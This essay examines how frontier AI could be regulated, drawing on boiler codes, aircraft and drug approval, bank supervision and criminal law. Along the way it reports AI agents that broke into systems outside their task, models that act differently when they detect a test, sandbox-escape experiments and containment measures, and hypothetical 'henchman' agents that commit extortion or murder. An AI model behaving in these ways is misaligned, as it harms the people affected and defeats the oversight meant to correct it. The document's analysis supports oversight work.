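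Commitment 8 therefore regulates the organisation around the model, much as the 1852 Act regulated a boat's engineers and pilots. An official can check whether a company has an assurance team and whether that team has enough computing power for testing. These checks would not show whether the model is safe, but a company with nobody responsible for a risk is unlikely to manage it well. The terms "healthy risk culture" and "appropriate resources" leave a lot to the official's judgement, as "suitable" lifeboats did in 1838. The Commission's publication draws on practices from other safety-critical industries to make these terms more definite, and gives developers a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

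The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and restrict a model's sale. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also evaluate models before release, and that the maximum fine is €15 million where that is more than 3% of yearly sales. The Commission's AI Office has opened separate channels for public complaints, for companies that build on other developers' models, and for whistleblowers.

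The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has few people for the work. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post.

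### Safety cases

A developer could make a safety case for a particular use of its system instead of following a list of rules. Regulators in nuclear power and other industries already rely on this method, and Kierans and colleagues cite several attempts to adapt it to AI. A safety case resembles the fuller analysis that ASME requires for complicated vessels, because both require engineers to reason about the particular design.

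Suppose a developer wants to test an agent's hacking ability and claims that the test won't damage anyone else's computers. The safety case might rest on four supporting claims:

- The test network has no route to the internet.
- If the agent finds a route anyway, monitoring software will alert staff within ten minutes.
- Staff can then stop every copy of the agent within another ten minutes.
- Twenty minutes is too short for the agent to do serious damage.

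An assessor would ask for evidence for each claim, such as a scan of the network or the results of a shutdown drill. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, there is a 5% chance that the network is not isolated. The other three claims must then all hold to prevent serious damage, and the chance that they do is 0.95³, or about 86%. The chance of serious damage is therefore 5% × 14%, or about 0.7%.

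That result depends on the claims failing independently. If one configuration mistake both opened a route to the internet and switched off the monitor, the chance of damage could be close to 5%. The final claim is also the hardest to support, because it depends on what the agent can do, which the developer may be running the test to find out. A safety case makes such weaknesses visible, which a checklist may not, but it does not supply the missing knowledge.

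A safety case can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. A developer that writes its own safety case has an incentive to stop looking for problems once the argument seems good enough. The assessor therefore needs the expertise to challenge the safety case and the authority to reject it.

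### Negligence law and licensed engineers

Standards can have some legal force even if no legislature adopts them. In an American negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what reasonable care involves. Kierans and colleagues argue that this already gives some weight to voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Following common industry practice is not always enough to avoid liability. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might be liable for omitting a cheap precaution that none of its rivals took.

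Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would put more of the responsibility on individual engineers. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence from a federal board, which would require standard training and proof of competence. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering and work with professional associations on technical and ethical standards. It could fine or suspend engineers who broke those standards, and people harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice.

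Sharma's main example of careless work is the rush to build AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in as little as four weeks, and one review of 62 of them found none fit for clinical use. Under Sharma's proposal, an engineer could refuse an order to release such a tool on the grounds that doing so would be malpractice, just as a doctor can refuse to see more patients than is safe.

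The proposal also addresses the problem that nobody seems responsible for a large team's work. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed at a hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The chief engineer blamed a colleague for a faulty design change, but the profession's conduct committee ruled that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma wants the same rule for whoever gives final approval to an AI product.

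Critics object that AI has no scientific standards for a licensed engineer to follow. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and that a profession can forbid its worst practices long before it has worked out the best ones. This is persuasive for the Covid tools, whose mistakes any competent statistician could have spotted, but less so for frontier models. An engineer can check a boiler design against the thickness formula before signing it, whereas one signing off a frontier model could only confirm that colleagues had followed the usual procedure, which may be inadequate.

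Licensing would also give engineers some protection, because courts in malpractice cases normally judge professionals by the customs of their profession. A licensed engineer who did what other good engineers do would probably win. The tugboat's owner had no such defence. Sharma sees the defence as fair protection against juries who don't understand the subject. But in a field where everyone might be omitting the same precaution, it would reduce the pressure to do better.

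The proposal has a more serious gap for frontier AI. Sharma would not require licences for laboratory research, on the grounds that researchers are not building systems for the public. The people who tested the research model behind most of the damage to Hugging Face might therefore not have needed a licence.

Sharma accepts that licensed professions often protect themselves, and may keep newcomers out or go easy on members who do bad work. Sharma proposes a well-funded board with many members from outside the profession, and close supervision by competition authorities. Engineering codes carry a similar risk. According to ASME's *Rules for Construction of Pressure Vessels* (2015), the committee that approved that edition had to include a balance of competing interests. That balance would be harder to achieve on an AI committee, because a few companies employ so many of the people who understand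 frontier models.

### A code for what surrounds the model

Even without a formula for the model, engineers know a good deal about the networks, computers and staff around it. A code could cover those first. Its rules might look like these, though no authority has adopted them in this form:

| Subject | A rule that an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Test networks | A hacking test has no route to the internet, and someone outside the test team confirms this before it starts |
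| Security | Only named staff can copy model weights, and two of them must approve each copy |
| Access | An agent's passwords work only for its own task and expire when the task ends |
| Monitoring | No test of a dangerous ability runs unless the monitoring software is on |
| Shutdown | Staff can stop every running copy within five minutes, and prove it in a drill every three months |
| Logging | The system records every action an agent takes, in a place the agent cannot alter |

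None of these rules requires anyone to predict what the model will do. Most are performance rules, so they could stay in force when a developer replaces its model. They also deal with faults that have already led to incidents, such as OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring software and the unintended internet access in tests of Claude. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with a similar shutdown rule, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

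Containing an agent is still harder than containing steam. Steam presses on a boiler with a force that engineers can calculate, whereas an agent can try one weakness after another and use what it learns. A network that contained last year's model may fail to contain a newer one. Inspectors could address this with a test like the pressure test of 1852. Before running a model in a test network, the developer would switch off the model's safeguards, instruct the model to escape and check whether it got out unnoticed.

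UK AISI's escape experiments with Claude Mythos 5.2 did much the same, and their weakest sandbox would clearly have failed. A network that passed would deserve less confidence than a boiler that held one and a half times its working pressure, because the next model might find a way out that this one missed. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new model, and it would help to test with the strongest model available, even if a weaker one would do the work.

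A code of this kind can bind only the organisation that runs the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, copies can run with no monitor, no log and no way for the developer to shut them down. The code could require a developer to show, before publishing, that the model would be acceptably safe without any of those protections. But the developer would then have to predict the model's behaviour from tests, which rules about its surroundings were meant to avoid.

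## Approval before release and permanent supervision: aviation, medicines and banking

Under approval regulation, a company must predict how its product will behave, and an official decides whether the evidence is good enough. Unlike a boiler code, this kind of regulation does not have to specify in advance what a safe product looks like.

Approval before release is the main rival to the four templates, partly because powerful people have moved towards it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States. That month OpenAI also proposed compulsory government testing before release. The US government, which had relied on voluntary testing, then made Anthropic withdraw two models it had just launched.

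### How an aircraft gets its certificate

An airliner needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of its design. The manufacturer applies for the certificate and agrees with the FAA on which safety rules the design must meet. If the design has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then proposes how to show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. It does most of this work itself, while the FAA reviews the results and has its own pilots fly the aircraft. The factory needs a separate approval, and so does each aircraft it builds.

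The manufacturer bears the burden of proof throughout. The FAA can refuse a certificate because evidence is missing, without having to show that the design is dangerous. After approval, the manufacturer must report certain failures and seek approval for significant changes, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

### One failure in a billion hours

The rules for airliners require that any system failure likely to cause a crash be "extremely improbable". Regulators take this to mean about once in a billion flight hours for each type of failure. They derived that number from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once every million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one every ten million hours. If an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, each can account for a hundredth of that rate, or one failure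 in a billion hours.

No manufacturer could demonstrate this by test flights alone. A year has about 8,766 hours, so a billion hours is

1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,766 ≈ 114,000 years

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to log a billion hours. Even if none failed, this would be weak evidence, because aircraft with exactly the permitted failure rate would have a 37% chance of the same result. For the usual 95% confidence, the thousand aircraft would have to fly for about 340 years without a failure.

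Regulators therefore also rely on evidence about the design. Suppose a flight control computer fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate the manufacturer can check by running 100 of them for about four months. If the aircraft carries two, either of which can fly it alone, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

That is ten times better than the target. But if 1% of failures disable both computers at once, the rate rises to about one in 10 million, 100 times worse than the target. Engineers therefore look for shared causes, such as a common power supply, and separate the two systems. They can do this because they know what each part is for and what it connects to.

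Software doesn't wear out as physical parts do, so it has no comparable failure rate. Aviation regulators instead ask for evidence of how the company wrote and checked the software. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and test every decision in its logic.

A frontier model offers neither kind of evidence. Nobody can trace any of its billions of weights to a requirement, and having a second copy of the model check the first has limited value. If the second copy misses half of the first's mistakes, the check only halves the failure rate. Models from different companies would probably share fewer mistakes, but they learn from much of the same text.

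Without evidence from the design, a regulator has to rely on tests, which can't demonstrate a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. It can accept a higher rate for uses where mistakes are minor or reversible. For more dangerous uses, it can require protections that engineers understand better than the model, such as an isolated network. If neither is enough, it has to refuse approval. Research into models' internal workings may eventually provide design evidence, but regulators can't yet use this research as they use a wiring diagram.

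### How a medicine gets approved

Drug regulators often approve products that nobody fully understands, so medicines may be a closer comparison for frontier AI than aircraft. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval process. A company first tests a molecule on animals, then needs the FDA's permission to test it on people. Phase I trials test for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a huge file of evidence, and the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug.

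Drug companies also bear the burden of proof, though the US took decades to put it on them. A 1906 law let the federal government act against most drugs only once they were on sale. Congress began requiring review before sale in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Since 1962, companies have also had to prove that their drugs work.

Trials still miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The same limit applies when an AI model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. Drug regulators accept this risk because a drug usually harms people one at a time, while doctors are watching for trouble, and because they can change the warnings or withdraw the drug. They also order further trials after approval, but companies often neglect them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs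 approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run such trials.

Clinical trials have two advantages that tests of frontier AI lack. A drug's effects don't change because it is being tested, whereas a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A drug that fails its trials also can't reach patients unless someone supplies it.

### Where approval fits frontier AI badly

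Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The veto gives companies a reason to test carefully, and the regulator bases its decision on the results. Companies also behave better because they will need approval for their next product. That incentive could be strong in AI, where developers release new models every few months.

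Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet, including a stable product. Unlike a molecule, a model keeps changing after approval, so a regulator would have to decide which changes make it a new model. A company that runs another developer's model and sets its safeguards may also need approval, even though it knows much less about the model than the developer does.

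Approval before sale also relies on the product doing little harm before then. An abandoned drug can sit safely on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs or data centres as well. The Hugging Face intrusion strengthens the case for earlier approval, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

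Drug regulators generally know what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate how often a drug causes it. With AI, experts may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. They may also fail to imagine the danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tested whether institutions could survive a bad economy but did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

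Finally, a veto works only if officials can find the companies that ignore it. Small laboratories might train models unnoticed, and larger ones could move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

### Where it might work

Approval is more practical when there are few companies to watch, as Carpenter (2024) argues in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier and explicitly preliminary essay. The joint paper adds that cloud companies or officials may be able to detect large training runs from the computing power they use. By 2026 there were dozens of language model developers, but only about five were at the frontier. A regulator could realistically supervise those five, but would struggle to supervise the companies that reached the same abilities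 more cheaply a year or two later.

Carpenter and Ezell don't regard the other obstacles as permanent either. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, alongside better statistics and clinical trials. Officials could similarly use reporting rules for AI to learn what to measure before they gain the power to block releases. Weaker rules in some countries don't necessarily lower standards elsewhere. Europe once had looser drug approval than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard, and many observers now think Europe's system is stricter.

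Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious weakness in this gradual approach. Drug law improved partly because disasters exposed its gaps, but if the first AI disaster were severe enough, there might be no good opportunity to learn from it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In his June essay, Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants compulsory tests and audits, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out the details. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control,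 and automated research that could make the other three worse.

Each developer would also have to start working with an independent evaluator within six months after the law is enacted. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk reports and the most capable models, and publish its own judgement. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

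Anthropic is less definite about who could stop a model, and offers lawmakers a range of options. An agency could act if the developer had not done the required work, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go through a court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

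With those limits, the proposal would be much weaker than aircraft certification. A manufacturer must wait for the FAA's certificate, while an AI developer could release its model unless the agency established one of the listed failures. The agency might have no grounds to act on a danger its own experts had found if the developer and the evaluator had both missed it. The limits do protect developers from arbitrary or political decisions, which are a reasonable concern when the tests are so uncertain.

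Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The thresholds partly answer the first accusation by exempting small companies, but a company that grew past them would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

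OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The tests would be compulsory, but without a veto the proposal does not meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation.

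*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique named after OpenAI's document, argues that the requirement would in practice cover only the models CAISI had time to evaluate. If five developers each released six models a year and one team needed three weeks for each evaluation, the team could complete about 17 of the 30, and the other 13 would be released untested. A developer that wanted less scrutiny might even benefit from submitting models when CAISI was busy.

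Khan also objects that many of the proposed measurements don't exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods with the companies it will measure. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, and Khan warns that this could happen quickly while the federal replacement took years to build. The warning is sound, because California's law is already in force. OpenAI says state laws should be overridden only once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, but Congress would have to write that condition into the law.

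### The executive order and the export controls

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in early June. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), it called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

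On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after launching them. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026), an unsigned blog post, states that American and British government testers had examined both models before the launch and found no universal way around their safeguards. It also cites a newspaper report in which a source close to Anthropic said the government had approved the launch of Fable 5. This is weak evidence of what officials had agreed to, but if it is accurate, the government changed its mind about a tested model within three days of its launch.

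Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and any developer that has watched a rival lose its best products has good reason to ask permission first. But no general law requires a developer to apply for a permit before releasing a model. The government has shown that it can stop a model, as a licensing authority can, but developers lack the published standards, deadlines and appeals that normally come with a licence. The Information reported in November that officials would not release details of the AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

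### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would give federal oversight a clearer legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Baeza Garcia traces the bill to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

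The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and duties increase with the developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check each year whether they followed it. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework itself was adequate. The organisation would cover internal use as well as released models and report at least every six months.

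Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count. Anthropic's framework allows 15 days and counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's blueprint refers to incidents involving deployed models, which on a plain reading would exclude an internal test like the one in July.

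The bill would not require approval before release, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. This reverses the burden of proof in aviation and medicine:

| Regime | Before release | Who can stop the product | Who must prove the case |
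|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | Show compliance with each safety rule | FAA | Manufacturer |
| Drug approval | Show safety and effectiveness in trials | FDA | Manufacturer |
| Anthropic's framework | Test the model and publish results | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Agency |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Undergo a CAISI evaluation | Nobody, under the evaluation process | No approval decision to make |
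| FRONTIER Act | Publish a report on the model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |

The reversal matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with frontier AI. If nobody can tell whether a drug is safe, patients don't get it, but a developer could generally go on selling a model whose safety was just as unclear.

Emergency orders would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June withdrawal, because the government could have given a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. Another weakness is that officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. As compute requirements fall, dangerous models could drop below 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could bring them back under the rules.

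The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for added requirements on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI bill and said the vote might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill approved by a committee that summer had reached the House floor.

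### Examiners who stay

Banks need permission to open, but most of their regulation comes afterwards. American agencies assign teams of examiners to the largest banks year-round. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and rate the bank on areas such as capital and management. If they find a problem, they can demand changes or restrict the bank's growth long before anyone considers closing it. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter.

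The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally assigns at least two resident inspectors to each American nuclear power station. They have offices at the plant and the right to enter almost any part of it without notice. They watch how the staff run the reactor and follow up on faults.

An examiner at an AI developer could do similar work, such as reading safety alerts, checking that monitoring software is on and attending the meetings where the developer decides on a release. Resident supervision suits a product that keeps changing. Three consecutive 30-day reviews would take 90 days, longer than Anthropic took to release its three new versions in autumn 2026. A resident examiner would already know the earlier versions and could concentrate on what had changed. The examiner would also see models that the developer used only internally, which an approval tied to release would not cover.

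Approval before release requires officials to make their biggest decision when they know least about how people will use the product. Supervisors can allow a limited release at first and relax the limits as evidence comes in. Regulators can also combine the two approaches, as they do for nuclear plants, which need a licence before they start and inspections for as long as they run.

Permanent supervision of AI developers would need few people by the standards of banking. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of bank examiners in American government at more than 60,000 in 2022. Fifty examiners at each of five AI developers would total 250, though they would be much harder to recruit. The FRONTIER Act comes close to permanent supervision by requiring continuing assessment of the largest developers, but it assigns those assessments to private organisations.

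Supervisors can still see a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review that year. Customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion in a day. An AI agent can also do serious damage in a day, so an examiner would need the authority to pause a test without waiting for a committee in Washington.

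### When supervisors are captured

Regulatory capture occurs when officials start to serve the industry they are supposed to control, and it can happen without bribery. Examiners who spend every day with a company's staff depend on them for information, come to share their assumptions and may hope to work there later. When Columbia professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's bank supervision in 2009, one employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

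Aviation has a related problem, because the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. It relied heavily on this arrangement when it certified Boeing's 737 Max. The aircraft had a new system that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had not fully informed the FAA of how powerful the system had become. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the certificate, but it lacked the independent knowledge to see that it should.

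The danger is probably greater in frontier AI. A few companies pay the leading experts far more than a government can. Officials also need those companies' help to understand the models and design the tests. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose its own government-licensed verifier, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier whose assessments proved inadequate, but it might not discover the problem until something had gone wrong.

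Assigning verifiers to developers at random, as Anthropic suggests, would remove much of the verifiers' incentive to please the developer, especially if developers paid into a common fund instead of paying their own verifiers. Governments can also bar examiners from joining a company they have recently supervised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one site, normally to seven years. An AI agency would probably need to move people sooner, but with each move it would lose some knowledge of how a particular developer works. It could partly make up for that loss by occasionally sending a second team to repeat some of the residents' work without seeing their conclusions first.

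## Criminal law: forbidding outcomes and punishing fault

Unlike a bank examiner, a prosecutor can wait until something goes wrong before trying to understand a company. Criminal law also doesn't require anyone to know how an offender's mind works. Legislators made burglary a crime without a theory of why people burgle, and the police can't say who will commit the next burglary. People, like frontier models, are unpredictable, and governments have long controlled people by forbidding certain conduct and punishing offenders. The same approach looks attractive for AI because a law against breaking into other people's computers doesn't need a compute threshold, an approved network design or a test of what a model can do.

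But most serious crimes require fault as well as a forbidden act, and fault is hard to find when an AI agent broke in without anyone telling it to.

### Guilty acts and guilty minds

Lawyers call the forbidden conduct the *actus reus*, or guilty act. It can be an omission, such as a parent's failure to feed a child. *Mens rea*, or guilty mind, is the state of mind that a crime requires. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that most American criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, which means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Courts can treat defendants who deliberately avoided learning those facts as if they had known them. Some crimes require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Criminal negligence covers people who should have noticed such a risk but didn't.

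Suppose a driver kills a pedestrian. If she aimed the car at him, she has committed murder. If she was racing through red lights, the crime is probably manslaughter. If she was driving carefully and he stepped out from behind a van, she has committed no crime, although the outcome is the same.

Strict liability crimes do not require fault. A company can be guilty of selling spoiled food even if everyone there believed it was fresh. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined these crimes to public welfare and regulatory matters with modest penalties, and that the Court presumes a crime requires fault when the punishment and stigma are severe.

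A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute an employee's state of mind to it. Under the American rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. Under the narrower English rule, the company is guilty only if the offender was a senior manager acting within their authority. Both rules require a guilty human, and an AI agent is not an employee or a manager.

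### Prosecuting the AI system

An AI agent might meet some of the requirements for a crime, but punishing it would achieve very little. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state laws, requires a voluntary act. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) points out that the code excludes reflexes and other movements that don't result from the person's "effort or determination". When an agent tries a password, fails and looks for another, its behavior is hard to describe as a reflex, though the code was plainly written with human bodies in mind. Slabe accepts that an AI system can act but denies that it has a state of mind.

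Scholars disagree more about intent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) holds that concepts such as intent and mens rea do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. According to the American law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay think the problem disappears if legal intent is "understood functionally rather than metaphysically". Courts already infer people's intent from what they do, and they attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. On this view, a prosecutor could draw evidence of intent from the reasoning text of the agents that recognised in July that the intrusion was outside their task.

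Gervais and Nay are probably right that a court could find intent in an AI agent if the law required it to. The comparison with corporations is less helpful, because a corporation's intent comes from the people who work there, while an agent would need intent of its own.

Even a court willing to find intent would struggle to deter an AI agent. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that agents built only to carry out their users' wishes would by default lack a human's fear of prison, disgrace and litigation. An agent that runs for only an hour has no career to lose. A developer could train a model to avoid anything that carries a penalty, but it could equally train the model to avoid the conduct itself, which would not require a trial.

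An agent also has no money to pay a fine and no liberty to lose. A court could order the deletion of its weights, but the loss would fall on the company that owned them, and any stolen copies would still work. If one copy of a model broke into a hospital's network while a thousand identical copies did legitimate work, the court would have to decide whether to delete them all. Europeans once put animals on trial, and *Law-Following AI* remarks that the practice mystifies people today. Trying an AI agent would have a similar defect, since only humans could be expected to learn from the verdict.

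### Designing agents to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* proposes using criminal law as a design requirement for agents instead of a threat against them. The law would treat agents as legal actors with duties but no rights, and would require them to refuse users' orders to break the law. The article contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it helps the user and they expect to get away with it. Henchmen may still behave well most of the time, as a drug smuggler may keep to the speed limit.

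In one of the article's scenarios, criminals tell an AI agent to find people who recently made a lot of money from cryptocurrency. It finds a 16-year-old boy, makes fake pornographic images of him and threatens to send them to everyone he knows unless he hands over 90% of his holdings. A human accomplice might refuse or go to the police, but an AI henchman would do neither, and the criminals could run thousands of them.

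Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe et al. think this is now unnecessary, because language models can read statutes as they are. The workshop proceedings report that an OpenAI model earned no higher than a B in law school exams in 2022, and that a later one earned several A+ grades in 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, so knowledge of the law is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

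Making an agent act on what it knows is harder. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that research on AI alignment undermines the idea that developers can build lasting legal compliance into AI systems. The reruns of the Claude Mythos 5 hacking test support this objection, since the model often went ahead with attacks it could identify as harmful.

O'Keefe et al. don't require perfect obedience to every law, and participants at the workshop gave good reasons not to. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as speed limits, and some rules are tolerable only because officials rarely enforce them. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman.

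The proposal is most convincing for AI agents used by governments. In another scenario, an American president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent, and the agents hack the opponent's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have a duty to disobey the order. Legal immunity and pardons can protect officials from punishment afterwards, so it matters more that whoever receives the order refuses it.

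O'Keefe et al. suggest enforcing this by requiring anyone who wants to use an agent in such a setting to show first that it follows the law. This would be a form of approval before release. It would give up much of what made criminal law attractive, because officials would again have to predict an agent's behaviour from tests that the agent might recognise.

### Making the company answer

American law can convict both an employee and the company if a manager orders the employee to break into a competitor's servers. But when the company's AI agents break in without being told to, nobody at the company has the necessary intent. The main federal hacking statute covers intentional access without authorisation, and the staff who ran OpenAI's tests in July did not intend any such access. Slabe calls the agents' conduct criminal "in substance", but finds no offence that squarely fits it.

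Mihailis Diamantis, a legal scholar, would fix the existing rule by treating an AI system's conduct as a company's own, like an employee's, if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. The whole law of corporate crime would then apply. Most offences would still require a state of mind, which Diamantis would let courts infer from patterns of harmful conduct.

Slabe admires this proposal but thinks prosecutors would find such patterns difficult and expensive to prove. They would also have to fit an AI system's behaviour into crimes that legislators defined with people in mind. Under *respondeat superior*, a company with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none.

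Slabe therefore proposes a failure-to-prevent offence modelled on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, prosecutors must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation. The organisation is then guilty, even if its directors did not know about the fraud, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Parliament had already used a similar structure for bribery and tax evasion.

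For AI, prosecutors would have to prove two elements:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute. They would not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include using it internally as well as releasing it to the public.

The company could then defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, or materially assisting or encouraging, such harm. It would have to prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely true than not.

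This design suits non-deterministic systems well because prosecutors would not need to explain why a model did something. The company would have to produce the evidence about its safeguards, which it already holds. The definition of deployment also covers internal tests, which rules tied to release do not.

Slabe describes the offence as essentially negligence with the burden of proof reversed, and that reversal could be challenged in American courts. The US Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, although legislatures may make defendants prove some defences. A company would argue that carelessness is really an element of this offence, so the state should have to prove it. Slabe's American precedents include the federal offence of failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024.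 But that offence requires the failure to be wilful, so it is only a partial precedent.

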